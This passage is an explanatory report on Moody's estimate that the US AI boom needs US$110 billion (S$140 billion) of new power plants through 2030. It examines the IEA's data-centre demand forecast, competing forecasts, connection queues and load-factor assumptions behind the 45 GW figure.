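# Moody's estimate that the US AI boom needs US$110 billion (S$140 billion) in new power plants

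## What Moody's estimated and what the figure covers

On 14 September 2026 Moody's Ratings, a credit-rating agency, estimated that building the power plants US data centres need would cost US$110 billion through 2030. The estimate covers 45 gigawatts (GW) of new plants. A gigawatt is a rate of producing or using electricity, and one GW is about the output of a traditional nuclear reactor. Data centres are buildings full of computers that run websites, cloud services and artificial intelligence. They draw electricity day and night, and their spread is driving the largest growth in US electricity demand in decades.

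The estimate also circulates as "$140b", which is the same sum in Singapore dollars. The Straits Times' *America’s AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows* (2026) reproduces a Bloomberg story for readers in Singapore, where a bare dollar sign usually means the Singapore dollar. Its first sentence gives both amounts, US$110 billion and S$140 billion, but the headline gives only the second. Anyone who takes the headline for US dollars overstates the estimate by about 27%, or US$30 billion, which would pay for another 12 GW of plants at the estimate's average price. Income Magazine's *Boom-ul AI în SUA va necesita investiții de 110 miliarde de dolari*, a Romanian article that draws on the same Bloomberg story, gives the sum as 110 billion dollars.

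Ryan Wobbrock, a senior vice-president in Moody's global infrastructure finance group, led the report. Public information about it comes from Bloomberg's story of 14 September, which quotes the report and an e-mail from Wobbrock. Bloomberg published the main results: the demand forecast, the capacity, a rough mix of plants, the building cost and the yearly cost. It did not publish the cost of each type of plant, the number of hours the plants were assumed to run or any allowance for breakdowns. Readers have to work those out from the totals.

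### Why a credit-rating agency counts power plants

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. Moody's rates utilities, which borrow to build power plants and expect to earn the money back from customers over decades. It also rates many of the technology companies whose data centres will use the electricity. So the agency wants to know how much these companies will have to build, who will borrow to pay for it, and what happens to the lenders if the forecast is wrong.

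Three days after the US estimate, Moody's published a similar one for Malaysia, which needs at least 14–17 GW of new plants over the next decade at a cost of 80–95 billion ringgit. According to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center growth to drive power investment, says Moody's* (2026), the agency expects the growth to strengthen utilities' credit in the long term if they build well. Until then, their leverage (debt relative to financial resources) will rise because they take on debt before the income arrives.

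The outcome is worse if a utility builds the plant and the data centre never comes, or uses half the expected power. Good (2024), writing for S&P Global, reported that both Moody's and its rival Fitch saw a credit risk in inaccurate forecasts of data-centre demand. In a report from the same summer, covered by Utility Dive, Moody's warned that utilities without proper safeguards would be exposed if the new demand failed to appear. The agency's web page *Data centers* still lists overbuilding among the industry's main risks, but adds that regulated US utilities should have time to adjust their plans to actual demand.

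Data-centre companies increasingly build or buy their own power plants. Moody's describes this trend as a threat to traditional power producers, which could lose the customers they are expanding to serve.

The issue concerns legislators as well as lenders. Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026), in a guide for the US Congress, note that legislators have concentrated on keeping data centres from raising other people's bills or making the grid less reliable. According to Wobbrock's report, this attention causes delays because politicians and regulators now take longer to review electricity rates.

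### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and cost per kilowatt

A gas plant with an installed capacity of 1 gigawatt (GW) can produce at most 1 GW at any moment. If it ran at full output for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would produce 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. The GW is a rate, like litres per minute from a tap, while the TWh is an amount, like litres of water.

No plant runs at full output all year. If a 1 GW plant produces 5.26 TWh in a year, which is 60% of its maximum, its capacity factor is 60%. If it cost US$2.4 billion to build, its cost per kilowatt is US$2,400, since one GW is a million kilowatts.

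A 1 GW solar farm might have a capacity factor of 25% and produce 2.19 TWh a year. Both plants add 1 GW to a national total, but the gas plant delivers more than twice as much electricity. A figure such as "45 GW of new plants" is therefore not enough to work out how much electricity the plants will produce without knowing what kind they are.

Moody's estimate of US$110 billion for 45 GW works out to an average of about US$2,440 per kilowatt, compared with roughly US$1,400 for its Malaysian estimate. The gap may partly reflect a different mix of plants, but Moody's has also pointed to lower building costs in Asia. Neither average is the price of a particular plant. The US average combines gas turbines, solar panels, batteries and reactors that owners are restarting, which differ a good deal in cost.

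Data centres are also measured in gigawatts, which causes confusion because the figure refers to the most power a data centre can draw, not the most a plant can supply. A 1 GW data centre does not necessarily need exactly 1 GW of power plants, since it may draw less than its maximum, and a plant may be out of service when the data centre needs full power.

### The reported components

The table follows the order in which an estimate like this one takes shape. The right-hand column is simple arithmetic on Bloomberg's figures.

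| Component | Reported figure | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres' electricity use in 2030 | 426 TWh, or 10% of US use, double the 2025 share | An average draw of 48.6 GW |
| New plants through 2030 | 45 GW | |
| Gas-fired plants | More than 30 GW | More than two-thirds of the total |
| Solar and storage | Most of the rest | Less than 15 GW together |
| Nuclear restarts | Less than 5% | Less than 2.25 GW |
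| Plants on data-centre sites | About 30% | About 13.5 GW, if the share refers to capacity |
| Building cost | US$110 billion | About US$2,440 per kilowatt |
| Added electricity costs | US$25–30 billion a year | |
| Part that data centres pay directly | Up to US$15 billion a year | At least US$10–15 billion a year left to allocate |

Moody's took the 426 TWh figure from the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that publishes energy forecasts. The figure is the total for 2030, including data centres already running today. It is a coincidence that the 48.6 GW of average use is close to the 45 GW of new plants, because the former is the yearly average for all data centres and the latter is the maximum output of new plants only. Existing plants will continue to supply much of the load.

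The list of power plants includes storage, although batteries don't generate electricity. They store it and release it later, with some loss. Grid planners still count their capacity in GW because they can deliver a certain amount of power at a given moment. The Straits Times does not separate solar from storage, so the published figures don't show how much of the roughly 15 GW would add electricity and how much would only shift it to a more useful hour.

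The on-site share is also unclear. On-site plants stand on the data centre's grounds and supply it directly, an arrangement the industry calls "behind-the-meter". Bloomberg put them at about 30% of the "total buildout", which could mean 30% of the gigawatts or 30% of the money (US$33 billion). Capacity is the more natural reading, and the two shares would be similar unless on-site plants cost much more or less per gigawatt than the rest.

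The story also puts the gas plants' additional gas use at about 4 billion cubic feet, without specifying whether that is per day or per year. Income Magazine converted the volume to 113 million cubic metres and also omitted the time unit. Only a daily figure is plausible for 30 GW of plants.

### What the US$110 billion leaves out

The US$110 billion covers generation, meaning power plants and the batteries that store electricity. It excludes the high-voltage transmission lines, substations and local grids that connect most plants to most data centres. These need expanding too. Wobbrock said data centres are growing faster than the grid can add generation, transmission and connections.

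Bloomberg's wording, "new power plants alone", and Moody's earlier practice both suggest that the estimate excludes transmission. *Perspectiva de 2026* (2026), the Portuguese edition of Moody's Ratings' January outlook for data centres worldwide, prices new power capacity using US construction costs for generation and excludes transmission, according to a note under its investment forecast. The September estimate very probably follows the same convention, though Bloomberg did not say so explicitly.

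Moody's 45 GW includes on-site power plants that run as a regular source of supply. Backup generators are separate. Most large data centres keep diesel generators that run only when the grid fails, and builders usually budget for them as part of the data centre's electrical equipment.

Then there are the data centres themselves, which cost far more than the plants that feed them. The January outlook forecast at least US$3 trillion of data-centre investment worldwide over five years. Insurance Journal reported the same forecast in English. It has three parts:

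- servers and other computing equipment
- the buildings, with their mechanical and electrical systems
- new power capacity

The US$110 billion equals less than 4% of that global total but is not part of it. The US and global forecasts assume different mixes of plants. In January, the analysts assumed that new combined-cycle gas plants, an efficient type that also uses the turbine's exhaust heat, would meet half of the extra power needs. In the September estimate, gas plants of all types make up more than two-thirds of the US capacity. Moody's Ratings cautioned in January that applying US costs everywhere might make the global total too high, since Asia-Pacific, where plants are cheaper to build, accounts for half of the growth in demand.

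But spending plans have grown since then. Moody's based the US$3 trillion on the plans of six large technology companies, which it put at US$500 billion for 2026. By October, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), four of them (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta) planned to spend up to about US$740 billion that year. Not all of that goes into data centres, and much of it goes abroad, but the total would pay for Moody's power plants more than six times over. The price of the plants is therefore unlikely to stop these companies from going ahead with a project, though the wait for them might.

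Spending on the grid is harder to compare with Moody's estimate. The Information reported that regulated US utilities expect to spend US$1.1 trillion to support growth in electricity demand, most of it due to AI, and to charge their customers for it. That is ten times Moody's figure, but it covers everything the utilities plan to spend on meeting that growth, whichever customers it comes from. It also omits some things that Moody's includes, such as plants that technology companies build for themselves. The same article also reported US$50 billion of planned gas pipelines and tens of billions of dollars in private transmission projects, which neither figure includes. Moody's US$110 billion is therefore only part of what AI will cost the US electricity system.

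In an earlier study, from 2025, Moody's estimated that utilities in Asia-Pacific would spend US$90–110 billion to meet the rise in data-centre demand by 2030, TechNode Global reported. The upper end of that range is the same as the US estimate, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

### How such an estimate comes together

Bloomberg's story does not include the calculation, but any estimate of this kind requires roughly the same steps, each using the result of the one before.

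1. Forecast how many TWh data centres will use in the target year, and subtract what they use already.
2. Work out how many GW of new plants the extra use requires. Demand peaks and breakdowns push the number up, while spare capacity in existing plants pushes it down.
3. Decide what kinds of plants these will be. This feeds back into the second step, since a GW of solar produces less electricity than a GW of gas.
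4. Multiply the GW of each kind by its cost per kilowatt.
5. Turn the building cost into a yearly bill by spreading it over the life of the plants and adding the investors' return, fuel and upkeep.

Subtracting existing demand makes any error in the first step proportionally larger. In the forecast that Moody's used, data centres' share of US electricity use doubles between 2025 and 2030, so a little under half of the 426 TWh is demand that already existed in 2025. If data centres' total use in 2030 were 10% lower, the growth since 2025 would shrink by nearly 20%. With everything else in proportion, that would remove 8 or 9 GW of new plants and about US$20 billion of the cost.

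## How much electricity US data centres will use in 2030

Moody's based its count of power plants on the International Energy Agency's (IEA) forecast that US data centres will use 426 TWh in 2030, so the count can be no more accurate than that forecast. The IEA starts from manufacturers' expected computer shipments and gives little weight to developers' announced data centres. Other forecasters use other methods, and one of them, S&P's 451 Research, expects data centres to use about 70% more electricity than the IEA does.

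### Which IEA forecast Moody's used

The 426 TWh forecast appears in the IEA's April 2026 report, Spencer and Singh's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, which puts US data centre use at 183 TWh in 2024 and 224 TWh in 2025. The IEA had made almost the same forecast a year earlier. *Energy demand from AI*, part of its April 2025 report, projected that US use would rise by around 240 TWh from the 2024 level, and Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption* took a figure of 425 TWh from the same report. Both IEA reports put the worldwide total for 2030 at about 945 TWh. Moody's comparison with 2025 suggests that it used the 2026 report.

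The IEA published its annual *World Energy Outlook* on 19 November 2026, two months too late for Moody's to use. *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* (Evans, 2026), published by Carbon Brief, reported that the main scenarios had changed little since the previous year, despite the disruption of energy supplies through the Strait of Hormuz. The headline of Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) also matches the April forecast. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) gave the worldwide total as about 1,000 TWh, which may be a small upward revision or just a rounder number. If the United States kept its 45% share of that total, it would use about 450 TWh, some 25 TWh more than Moody's assumed, so there is no sign of a large change to the US figure.

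### From server shipments to terawatt-hours

The IEA's model follows an approach that the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed over two decades. The model, as Spencer and Singh describe it, has four main steps.

1. Count the machines. The IEA takes past and projected server shipments from the market-research firm IDC and checks them against other industry sources. Shipments, together with an assumed lifetime for each server, give the number in use. The agency also estimates the stock of storage drives and network equipment.
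2. Work out how much power the machines draw, given how hard they work.
3. Divide the machines among countries. IDC's regional sales data do most of the work here, with help from data on local markets and databases of data-centre projects.
4. Add cooling, power supply and lighting.

For servers, the second step uses a short formula:

E = (P_max − P_idle) × u + P_idle

P_max is the most power a server draws in operation, P_idle is what it draws when idle, and u is its utilisation, the share of its capacity in use. If an AI server drew 10 kilowatts at most and 2 kilowatts when idle, then at 60% utilisation it would draw (10 − 2) × 0.6 + 2 = 6.8 kilowatts on average and use about 60,000 kilowatt-hours a year.

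The fourth step multiplies that by the building's power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total electricity use divided by the part that reaches the computing equipment. A PUE of 1.3 means cooling and other overheads add 30%. The IEA does this separately for hyperscale sites, which the largest technology companies run; colocation and service-provider sites, which rent out space or computing; and enterprise sites, which other organisations run for themselves. It then adds up the results.

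Computing equipment in US data centres uses 345 TWh in 2030 and the average PUE is 1.23, which gives a total of 426 TWh, allowing for rounding. In 2025 the figures were 173 TWh and 1.30. The equipment's use doubles, but the total rises by only 90% because the buildings waste a smaller share of their electricity. With the 2025 PUE, the 2030 total would be about 22 TWh higher.

Most of the growth comes from AI. AI servers contain accelerators, chips that carry out many calculations at once, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). The IEA expects annual accelerator shipments worldwide to reach 2.2 times their 2025 level by 2030, in line with industry projections. By then manufacturers would add around 20 GW of servers containing these chips a year. AI-focused data centres would use about 465 TWh worldwide, more than three times as much as in 2025 and roughly half of the total for all data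 centres.

Shipments are a sound starting point because a company that buys tens of thousands of AI servers will almost certainly run them, whereas a developer can announce a data centre that nobody ever builds, or ask for a grid connection in several places. The later steps of the method are weaker. Raising the imaginary server's utilisation from 60% to 70% adds 12% to its electricity use, and few outsiders know how heavily companies use their servers. The division among countries is also uncertain. If more of the world's servers end up in the United States than the sales data suggest, the US figure will be too low even if the world total is right.

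### The growth since 2025

New plants are needed to meet the increase in data centres' electricity use since 2025. If total US use stayed constant while data centres' share of it doubled to 10%, their use would rise from 213 TWh in 2025 to 426 TWh in 2030, an increase of roughly 210 TWh.

The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that total US electricity use will rise by nearly 2% a year. Moody's figures imply a US total of about 4,260 TWh in 2030, which at 2% annual growth means about 3,860 TWh in 2025. If data centres' share in 2025 was 5%, half their 2030 share, they would have used 193 TWh that year, and their use would grow by 233 TWh by 2030.

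Spencer and Singh's figures are more precise than a rounded share. They show demand rising by 202 TWh, from 224 TWh in 2025 to 426 TWh in 2030, so existing demand is slightly more than half of the 2030 total. This implies that the share in 2025 was between 5% and 6%, so the rise to 10% is only loosely a doubling. The IEA also expects data centres to account for around half of the growth in total US electricity use, or about 200 TWh of the roughly 400 TWh implied by the figures above.

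The round figure of 210 TWh is about 4% higher than the IEA's, a small error compared with the others in the estimate. Using 210 TWh in a year means an average draw of 24 GW.

### The IEA's four cases

The 426 TWh belongs to the IEA's Base Case, its central projection. The agency also models three alternatives:

- **Lift-Off:** people adopt AI faster, and manufacturers, governments and grid operators clear the bottlenecks in chips, equipment and connections.
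- **High Efficiency:** people use AI and other digital services as much as in the Base Case, but with smaller and more efficient models, and some of the computing may move out of data centres and onto local devices.
- **Headwinds:** AI spreads more slowly, companies struggle to make money from it and cut investment, and local constraints delay construction.

The IEA gives a US figure only for the Base Case. The last two columns below assume that US use would differ from the Base Case by the same percentage as world use.

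| Case | World, 2030 | US, 2030 | US growth since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,008 TWh | About 454 TWh | About 230 TWh |
| Base | 945 TWh | 426 TWh | 202 TWh |
| High Efficiency | 868 TWh | About 391 TWh | About 167 TWh |
| Headwinds | 833 TWh | About 376 TWh | About 152 TWh |

Even in the pessimistic case, three-quarters of the growth occurs. The cases differ much more after 2030. By 2035, they range from 942 TWh to 1,637 TWh worldwide, though the IEA calls its figures for that year exploratory.

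The gap between the highest and lowest cases for 2030 shrank from roughly 550 TWh in the 2025 edition to 175 TWh a year later. In the 2025 edition, data centres' use tripled by 2030 in the Lift-Off Case, which would be about 1,250 TWh, and levelled off at around 700 TWh in the Headwinds Case. Spencer and Singh write that the Lift-Off Case came down because physical bottlenecks now make very fast growth before 2030 less likely. They describe the Headwinds Case as largely unchanged, but its figure for 2035 rose from around 700 TWh to 942 TWh. They also write that it now diverges from the Base Case somewhat later, because investment is strong and energy-hungry uses of AI are spreading.

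Some narrowing makes sense, since companies have ordered more of the servers that will be running in 2030. But a US range of about 80 TWh seems too narrow, because forecasters disagree by more than that about how much electricity US data centres used in 2025.

### Why the central forecast barely moved

Much of what happened between the two editions pointed to higher electricity use. The leading data-centre companies announced a 75% increase in capital spending for 2026, to US$715 billion. Developers had enough projects planned worldwide to at least double the sector's capacity. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

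The IEA left its 2030 figure unchanged because it doubts that the industry can turn all this money into working data centres in time. The tightest limit is memory. AI chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly and takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. A leading GPU system had less than 150 gigabytes in 2023, and one in 2027 will have more than 1,000. Manufacturers couldn't keep up with demand, so memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to around three weeks'.

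A new memory factory takes about two years to start operating, so the shortage could last at least until late 2027. Analysts cited by Spencer and Singh estimate that until then, current memory production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year, roughly what the Base Case requires. A boom in orders therefore can't raise electricity use much above the forecast in the next year or so.

Spending is a poor measure of future electricity use. The four largest spenders' plans for 2026, up to about US$740 billion by October, already exceed what the IEA had counted for a larger group in April, but some of the increase will pay for more expensive memory rather than more machines.

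Grid delays are the second limit. A data centre can be ready in two to three years, but in many places a grid connection takes five to ten. Transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the site, take two to three years to arrive. Some developers are trying to avoid the wait by building their own power plants, but this helps only if they can get turbines.

The effect of local opposition is harder to estimate. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth US$98 billion, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by Spencer and Singh. Advanced AI data centres cost US$40,000–50,000 per kilowatt including their computers, so that sum would buy about 2–2.5 GW. The IEA expects the United States to add about 48 GW of data-centre capacity between 2025 and 2030, or 2.4 GW a quarter. Opponents thus held up about as much capacity in one quarter as the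 IEA expects the country to add in an average quarter. This doesn't show that they could stop the growth, because a delayed project may still go ahead and a blocked one may move to another county. But the opposition is large enough to take seriously, especially if states respond by withdrawing tax breaks.

The Base Case implies US$3.9 trillion of data-centre investment worldwide from 2026 to 2030, more than the companies can pay from their own funds. If lenders and shareholders lose confidence in AI's profits, construction will slow even if memory and the grid don't limit it.

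The IEA estimates that data centres' electricity use grew by 17% worldwide in 2025, as it had projected. This supports the forecast less than a measured figure would, because the agency made the estimate before the big technology companies had reported their consumption for that year, and it used the same kind of model for both the forecast and the estimate.

The IEA places most of the potential for electricity use above its Base Case after 2030, but some of it could come sooner. If new memory factories open in late 2027, manufacturers will have two or three years to ship more servers than the Base Case assumes. Whether those servers would be running by 2030 depends largely on the grid.

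### Rival forecasts

Other forecasters mostly expect more demand than the IEA. S&P's technology research firm, 451 Research, expects US data centres to use 728 TWh in 2030. The Dutch bank Rabobank expects their demand to grow by about 300 TWh, over 40% more than the 210 TWh used in Moody's estimate. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which works closely with US utilities, published scenarios in *Powering Intelligence 2026* in which data centres use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030.

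| Forecaster | Use in 2025 | Use in 2030 | Growth | Method and definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2026 | 224 TWh | 426 TWh | 202 TWh | Server shipments; hyperscale, colocation and enterprise sites, without crypto-mining |
| Rabobank | – | – | About 300 TWh | Forecast of added demand |
| S&P's 451 Research | 366 TWh | 728 TWh | 362 TWh | Power demand of data-centre sites, including crypto-mining |
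| EPRI, 2026 | – | 9–17% of US use, or about 380–720 TWh | – | Low to high scenarios, as a share of US electricity |

This section converts EPRI's percentages into TWh using the US total of 4,260 TWh implied by Moody's figures. The upper end should be somewhat higher, because data centres on that scale would themselves raise the total. Moody's 10% is near the bottom of EPRI's range, and 451 Research's forecast is near the top.

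Most of the 302 TWh gap between the IEA's and 451 Research's forecasts for 2030 arises because 451 Research starts from a higher estimate of use in 2025. Their growth rates are similar, with the IEA expecting use to rise by 90% over the five years and 451 Research by 99%. If use grew at 451 Research's faster rate from the IEA's 2025 figure of 224 TWh, it would reach about 446 TWh in 2030, only 20 TWh more than the IEA expects.

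Part of the difference in 2025 comes from definitions. 451 Research has included cryptocurrency mines in its US power forecasts. These are warehouses of machines that run calculations to earn digital coins, and they use a lot of electricity. The IEA's model excludes them, since it covers only servers, storage and network equipment in its three types of data centre. It also excludes the networks that carry data between data centres and users. But definitions are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because crypto-mines would have to use 142 TWh a year to account for it by themselves, nearly two-thirds as much as all the data centres that the IEA counts.

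The starting point also depends on whether a forecaster counts machines or buildings. A building can have far more capacity than its machines use, because operators fill it gradually and rarely run everything at once. Forecasters who start from a building's capacity therefore have to guess its load factor. The IEA counts only installed equipment.

Nobody has good measurements to check either approach against. Spencer and Singh call the data patchy, and they had to work out the electricity use of Amazon's cloud business, the largest in the world, from its water use. The IEA's estimates of past use have also changed. Its *Electricity 2024* report, quoted in *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024), estimated that US data centres used around 200 TWh in 2022, but the agency's current figure for 2023 is 154 TWh. An error of 50 TWh in past use is quite possible, and it would equal a quarter of the growth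 that Moody's estimate has to cover.

Critics have mostly argued that the IEA's estimate is too low. Alex de Vries, a researcher at VU Amsterdam who studies the energy use of digital technology, said in Scientific American's *Data Centers Will Use Twice as Much Energy by 2030* that the IEA's 2025 report was probably an underestimate and "a bit vague" about AI. The limit on memory production is a good reason to doubt forecasts of much faster growth in the next two years, but it doesn't address the possibility that data centres already use more electricity than the IEA thinks.

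An error in the 2025 starting level, though, matters less for the power plants than it seems. If data centres used more electricity that year than the IEA estimates, existing plants were already producing it. Moody's estimate depends on the increase by 2030, which realistically ranges from about 150 TWh in the scaled Headwinds Case to 300 TWh or more. The IEA's 202 TWh is in the lower half of that range. The US$110 billion estimate would rise or fall with the increase.

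### Connection queues in Texas

A much simpler way to forecast demand would be to add up the power developers have requested. Before a large data centre can draw power from the grid, its developer must apply to the grid operator, which studies whether the grid can carry the load and what upgrades it would need. These applications form the connection queue.

Texas shows the problem with this method. Spencer and Singh use it as a case study, and its grid operator, ERCOT, publishes unusually clear data. By December 2024, large customers had asked for around 63 GW, about three-quarters of it for data centres. Requests reached 130 GW four months later and were over 230 GW by January 2026. Texas's record demand from all customers is 85 GW.

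If customers built everything in that queue, one state's new large loads would exceed the 226 GW of data-centre capacity that the IEA expects worldwide in 2030. About 160 GW of the requests came from data centres, compared with 114 GW installed worldwide in 2025. The world's chip factories couldn't supply all those data centres by 2030. At 25 GW of AI servers a year, filling them would take the factories' entire output for more than six years, before allowing for cooling.

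Developers ask for so much power because an application costs little compared with a data centre, and a place in the queue is valuable when connections take years. A developer who isn't sure where to build has good reason to apply in several places, and one who has no customer yet can apply in the hope of finding one. These applications may be reasonable for the developers, but their total is meaningless as a forecast of how much electricity data centres will use.

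Wind and solar developers also had a long queue in Texas at the same time, with 225 GW waiting to connect, and they will not build all of it either. Many grid operators now ask for larger deposits and evidence that a project is ready, which should remove the weakest applications. Others ration connections. In Alberta, Canada, data centre developers asked for 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator set a temporary limit of 1.2 GW.

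Satellite images give a better idea of how much developers are building. The IEA tracked 21 very large AI data centres in the United States, each designed for between 0.6 and 5 GW. It estimated from completed floor space that their total capacity had tripled in 18 months to just over 6 GW, which is less than 3% of the Texas queue.

The queue does show where developers want to build, and its near-fourfold rise in a little over a year would be unlikely if demand were weak. But it doesn't show how much electricity their data centres will use, and a utility that planned for the whole queue would overbuild.

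### Efficiency per task against growing use

The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen tenfold or more a year in recent years, according to the IEA. Google reported that the energy for a typical text prompt to its Gemini model fell 33-fold in the 12 months to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours. Better chips account for only part of the decline, since leading AI processors improve their performance per watt by roughly 30–40% a year. Much of the rest comes from software, through smaller models that do the same work and better ways of sharing a chip among many users.

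Spencer and Singh assume 10 billion ordinary chatbot queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, and a generous 1 watt-hour for each. That comes to roughly 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use today. Short questions and answers alone would not require 45 GW of new power plants.

AI companies increasingly sell agents, systems that plan a job, use other software, check their results and try again. Each step runs the model again, often with reasoning switched on, which makes it write out long intermediate work before it answers. Spencer and Singh estimate that one mid-sized model uses 0.05 watt-hours of GPU electricity for a simple text answer and 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much, for a moderate agent task of four to six steps with reasoning. An agent can also keep working when nobody is waiting for it, so human attention no longer limits how much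 computing a person can use.

At the higher figure of 50 watt-hours, the same 10 billion requests a day would use about 180 TWh a year, close to the entire growth that the IEA forecasts for the United States. Nobody expects every search to become an agent's task, and tenfold efficiency improvements each year for three years would cut the 50 watt-hours to 0.05. The comparison shows only that either more demanding tasks or better efficiency could outweigh the other. Cheaper tasks also encourage people to use more of them, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox after William Stanley Jevons, who observed it with coal in the nineteenth century.

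This contest matters less than one might expect for a forecast built on shipments. The IEA's model counts servers rather than multiplying tasks by energy per task, and a busy server draws about the same power whether it answers a million questions an hour or a thousand. Greater efficiency lowers electricity use only if companies buy fewer chips or leave some idle. While chips are scarce and customers are waiting, companies are more likely to sell the extra capacity. Efficiency gains before 2030 should therefore mostly increase the amount of AI used and reduce electricity use only slightly, which fits the modest 8% saving in the IEA's High Efficiency Case.

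The opposite could happen once supply catches up. If efficiency then improves faster than people find new uses for AI, companies will cut their orders, and the servers counted in the later years of the forecast will not ship. Outsiders have little information for predicting which will happen. Google and OpenAI have published the energy use of an average text query, but no company that has released such a figure has also disclosed how its planned capacity divides among chatbots, agents, video and training new models.

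## How many power plants that demand requires

Under ordinary planning assumptions, an extra 210 TWh of data-centre use requires about 37 GW of capacity that the grid can count on when supply is tightest. If solar farms and batteries provide some of it, the requirement rises to about 45 GW of installed capacity, the same as Moody's figure. Moody's method isn't public, so this is a reconstruction, and other assumptions lead to the same total.

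The calculation assumes that existing plants have no spare capacity and that data centres never reduce their use when the grid is short of power. If either assumption is wrong, the country could need far fewer new plants.

### From 210 TWh to 37 GW

1. Divide 210 TWh by 8.76 to get the average power use, 24 GW.
2. Divide that by the load factor, which here means average use as a share of maximum use. At a load factor of 75%, data centres that average 24 GW draw 32 GW at their busiest.
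3. Add a reserve margin, the capacity that grid operators hold above expected peak demand in case plants break down or the forecast is wrong. A margin of 15% brings the total to 37 GW.

As a formula:

dependable capacity = (added TWh ÷ 8.76) ÷ load factor × (1 + reserve margin)

With the IEA's exact growth of 202 TWh instead of the rounded 210, the answer is 35 GW.

Levitt and Giuffre, two analysts at S&P Global, write that the grid needs about 100 GW of capacity to serve 85 GW of new data-centre demand reliably. That is a margin of about 18%, close to the 15% used here, and it would raise the 37 GW to just under 38 GW. A grid can manage with such a small margin because hundreds of plants share the reserve and rarely fail together. A data centre that relies on its own gas plant has to build 30–70% more capacity than it uses, according to Spencer and Singh.

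### Which load factor to use

The load factor is harder to determine, partly because people divide average use by different quantities. In *Beyond the Headlines*, Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy E3 divide average demand by the highest demand a site actually reaches, which gives 80–90% for data centres and 30–40% for the average household. CloudHQ, a data-centre developer, paid for the study. EPRI's *Win-Win Watts* (2026) gives 70–90% of operational capacity as the usual planning assumption for data centres, and about 55% for the US electricity system as a whole. It warns that real data centres may differ, depending on their age, size and type of work.

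The result is lower if the comparison is with stated capacity. Developers ask the utility for enough power to run the computers, cooling and everything else, plus a design margin (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, 2026). According to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), a new data centre's actual peak is typically well below its stated maximum.

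EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* gives scenarios for 2030 with 56–132 GW of computing equipment, measured by its nominal capacity, and 380–790 TWh of electricity use. That use averages 43–90 GW, or 68–77% of the equipment's capacity, but it includes cooling, which the capacity figure leaves out. If cooling and other overheads add 23% to the equipment's power demand, as the IEA expects for 2030, average use is roughly 55–63% of what the whole sites could draw.

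The IEA's own figures give a still lower ratio of average use to capacity, at 48%. The IEA expects US data centres to add 48 GW of capacity between 2025 and 2030, while their average use rises by 23 GW. A utility that planned for all 48 GW and added a 15% reserve would build 55 GW of dependable plants for the same 23 GW rise in average use.

The load factor also depends on the type of work servers do. Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030 servers training AI models will use 80% of their computing capability on average, while inference servers, which run finished models for users, will use only 20%. An idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. Under the IEA's server formula, a training server would average 84% of its rated power and an inference server 36%. If AI companies shift from training towards serving users, the load factor may fall, and the country would then need more plants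 for each TWh.

| Load factor | Maximum use | Dependable capacity with a 15% reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 GW | 31 GW |
| 80% | 30 GW | 34 GW |
| 75% | 32 GW | 37 GW |
| 70% | 34 GW | 39 GW |
| 55% | 44 GW | 50 GW |

The right maximum for counting power plants is the combined draw of all data centres when the grid has the least spare capacity. Data centres don't all peak at the same moment, so their combined load factor should be higher than that of a typical site. This is a good reason to use a load factor well above 55%, and 75% is near the cautious end of the usual planning range.

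Planners increasingly have measurements of how the power use of real data centres varies over time. EPRI's *DCFlex Deliverables* include a library of these patterns, or load shapes, published in October 2025. In July 2026 EPRI released a web version with hourly data from several facilities, which planners can compare by size, ownership and type of work.

### From 37 GW to 45 GW

Installed capacity has to exceed dependable capacity because some plants can't deliver their rated output when the grid needs it. Planners therefore give each type of plant a capacity credit, the share of its rated output that they count towards meeting peak demand. Solar gets a low credit where supply is tightest after sunset or early on winter mornings. Batteries get a higher credit, but a four-hour battery is of limited use in a cold spell that lasts all night. Gas and nuclear plants can count in full in this calculation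 because the reserve margin already allows for breakdowns.

Moody's expects more than 30 GW of gas plants and up to about 2 GW of nuclear restarts, or about 32 GW together. To reach 37 GW at peak, the other 13 GW, which is solar and storage, would have to contribute 5 GW, an average of 38% of its capacity. A mix of 8 GW of solar at 20% and 5 GW of batteries at 70% would be enough. These percentages are only illustrative, but neither is extreme, so 45 GW in total is a reasonable estimate.

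A calculation based on annual generation, without considering peak demand, can also reach 45 GW. If the gas plants run at a capacity factor of 60%, the nuclear plants at 90%, and the remaining 13 GW is all solar at 25%, they would produce about 158, 16 and 28 TWh a year. The total of 202 TWh is exactly the growth that the IEA forecasts. Moody's may have calculated how many plants would generate the extra electricity over a year, so the match with 45 GW doesn't show which method the agency used.

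In both versions, new plants meet all the growth in demand. Moody's may have made the same assumption, or started with a higher need and subtracted some spare capacity. At a load factor of 55%, for example, data centres would need 50 GW of dependable capacity, and 13 GW of spare capacity at existing plants would bring the need for new ones back to 37 GW.

### Spare capacity and delayed retirements

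US coal and combined-cycle gas plants ran at 50–55% of their capacity on average over the past decade, according to Levitt and Giuffre. They could generate much more electricity on a mild night in April. But many already run at full output on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, when data centres also need power.

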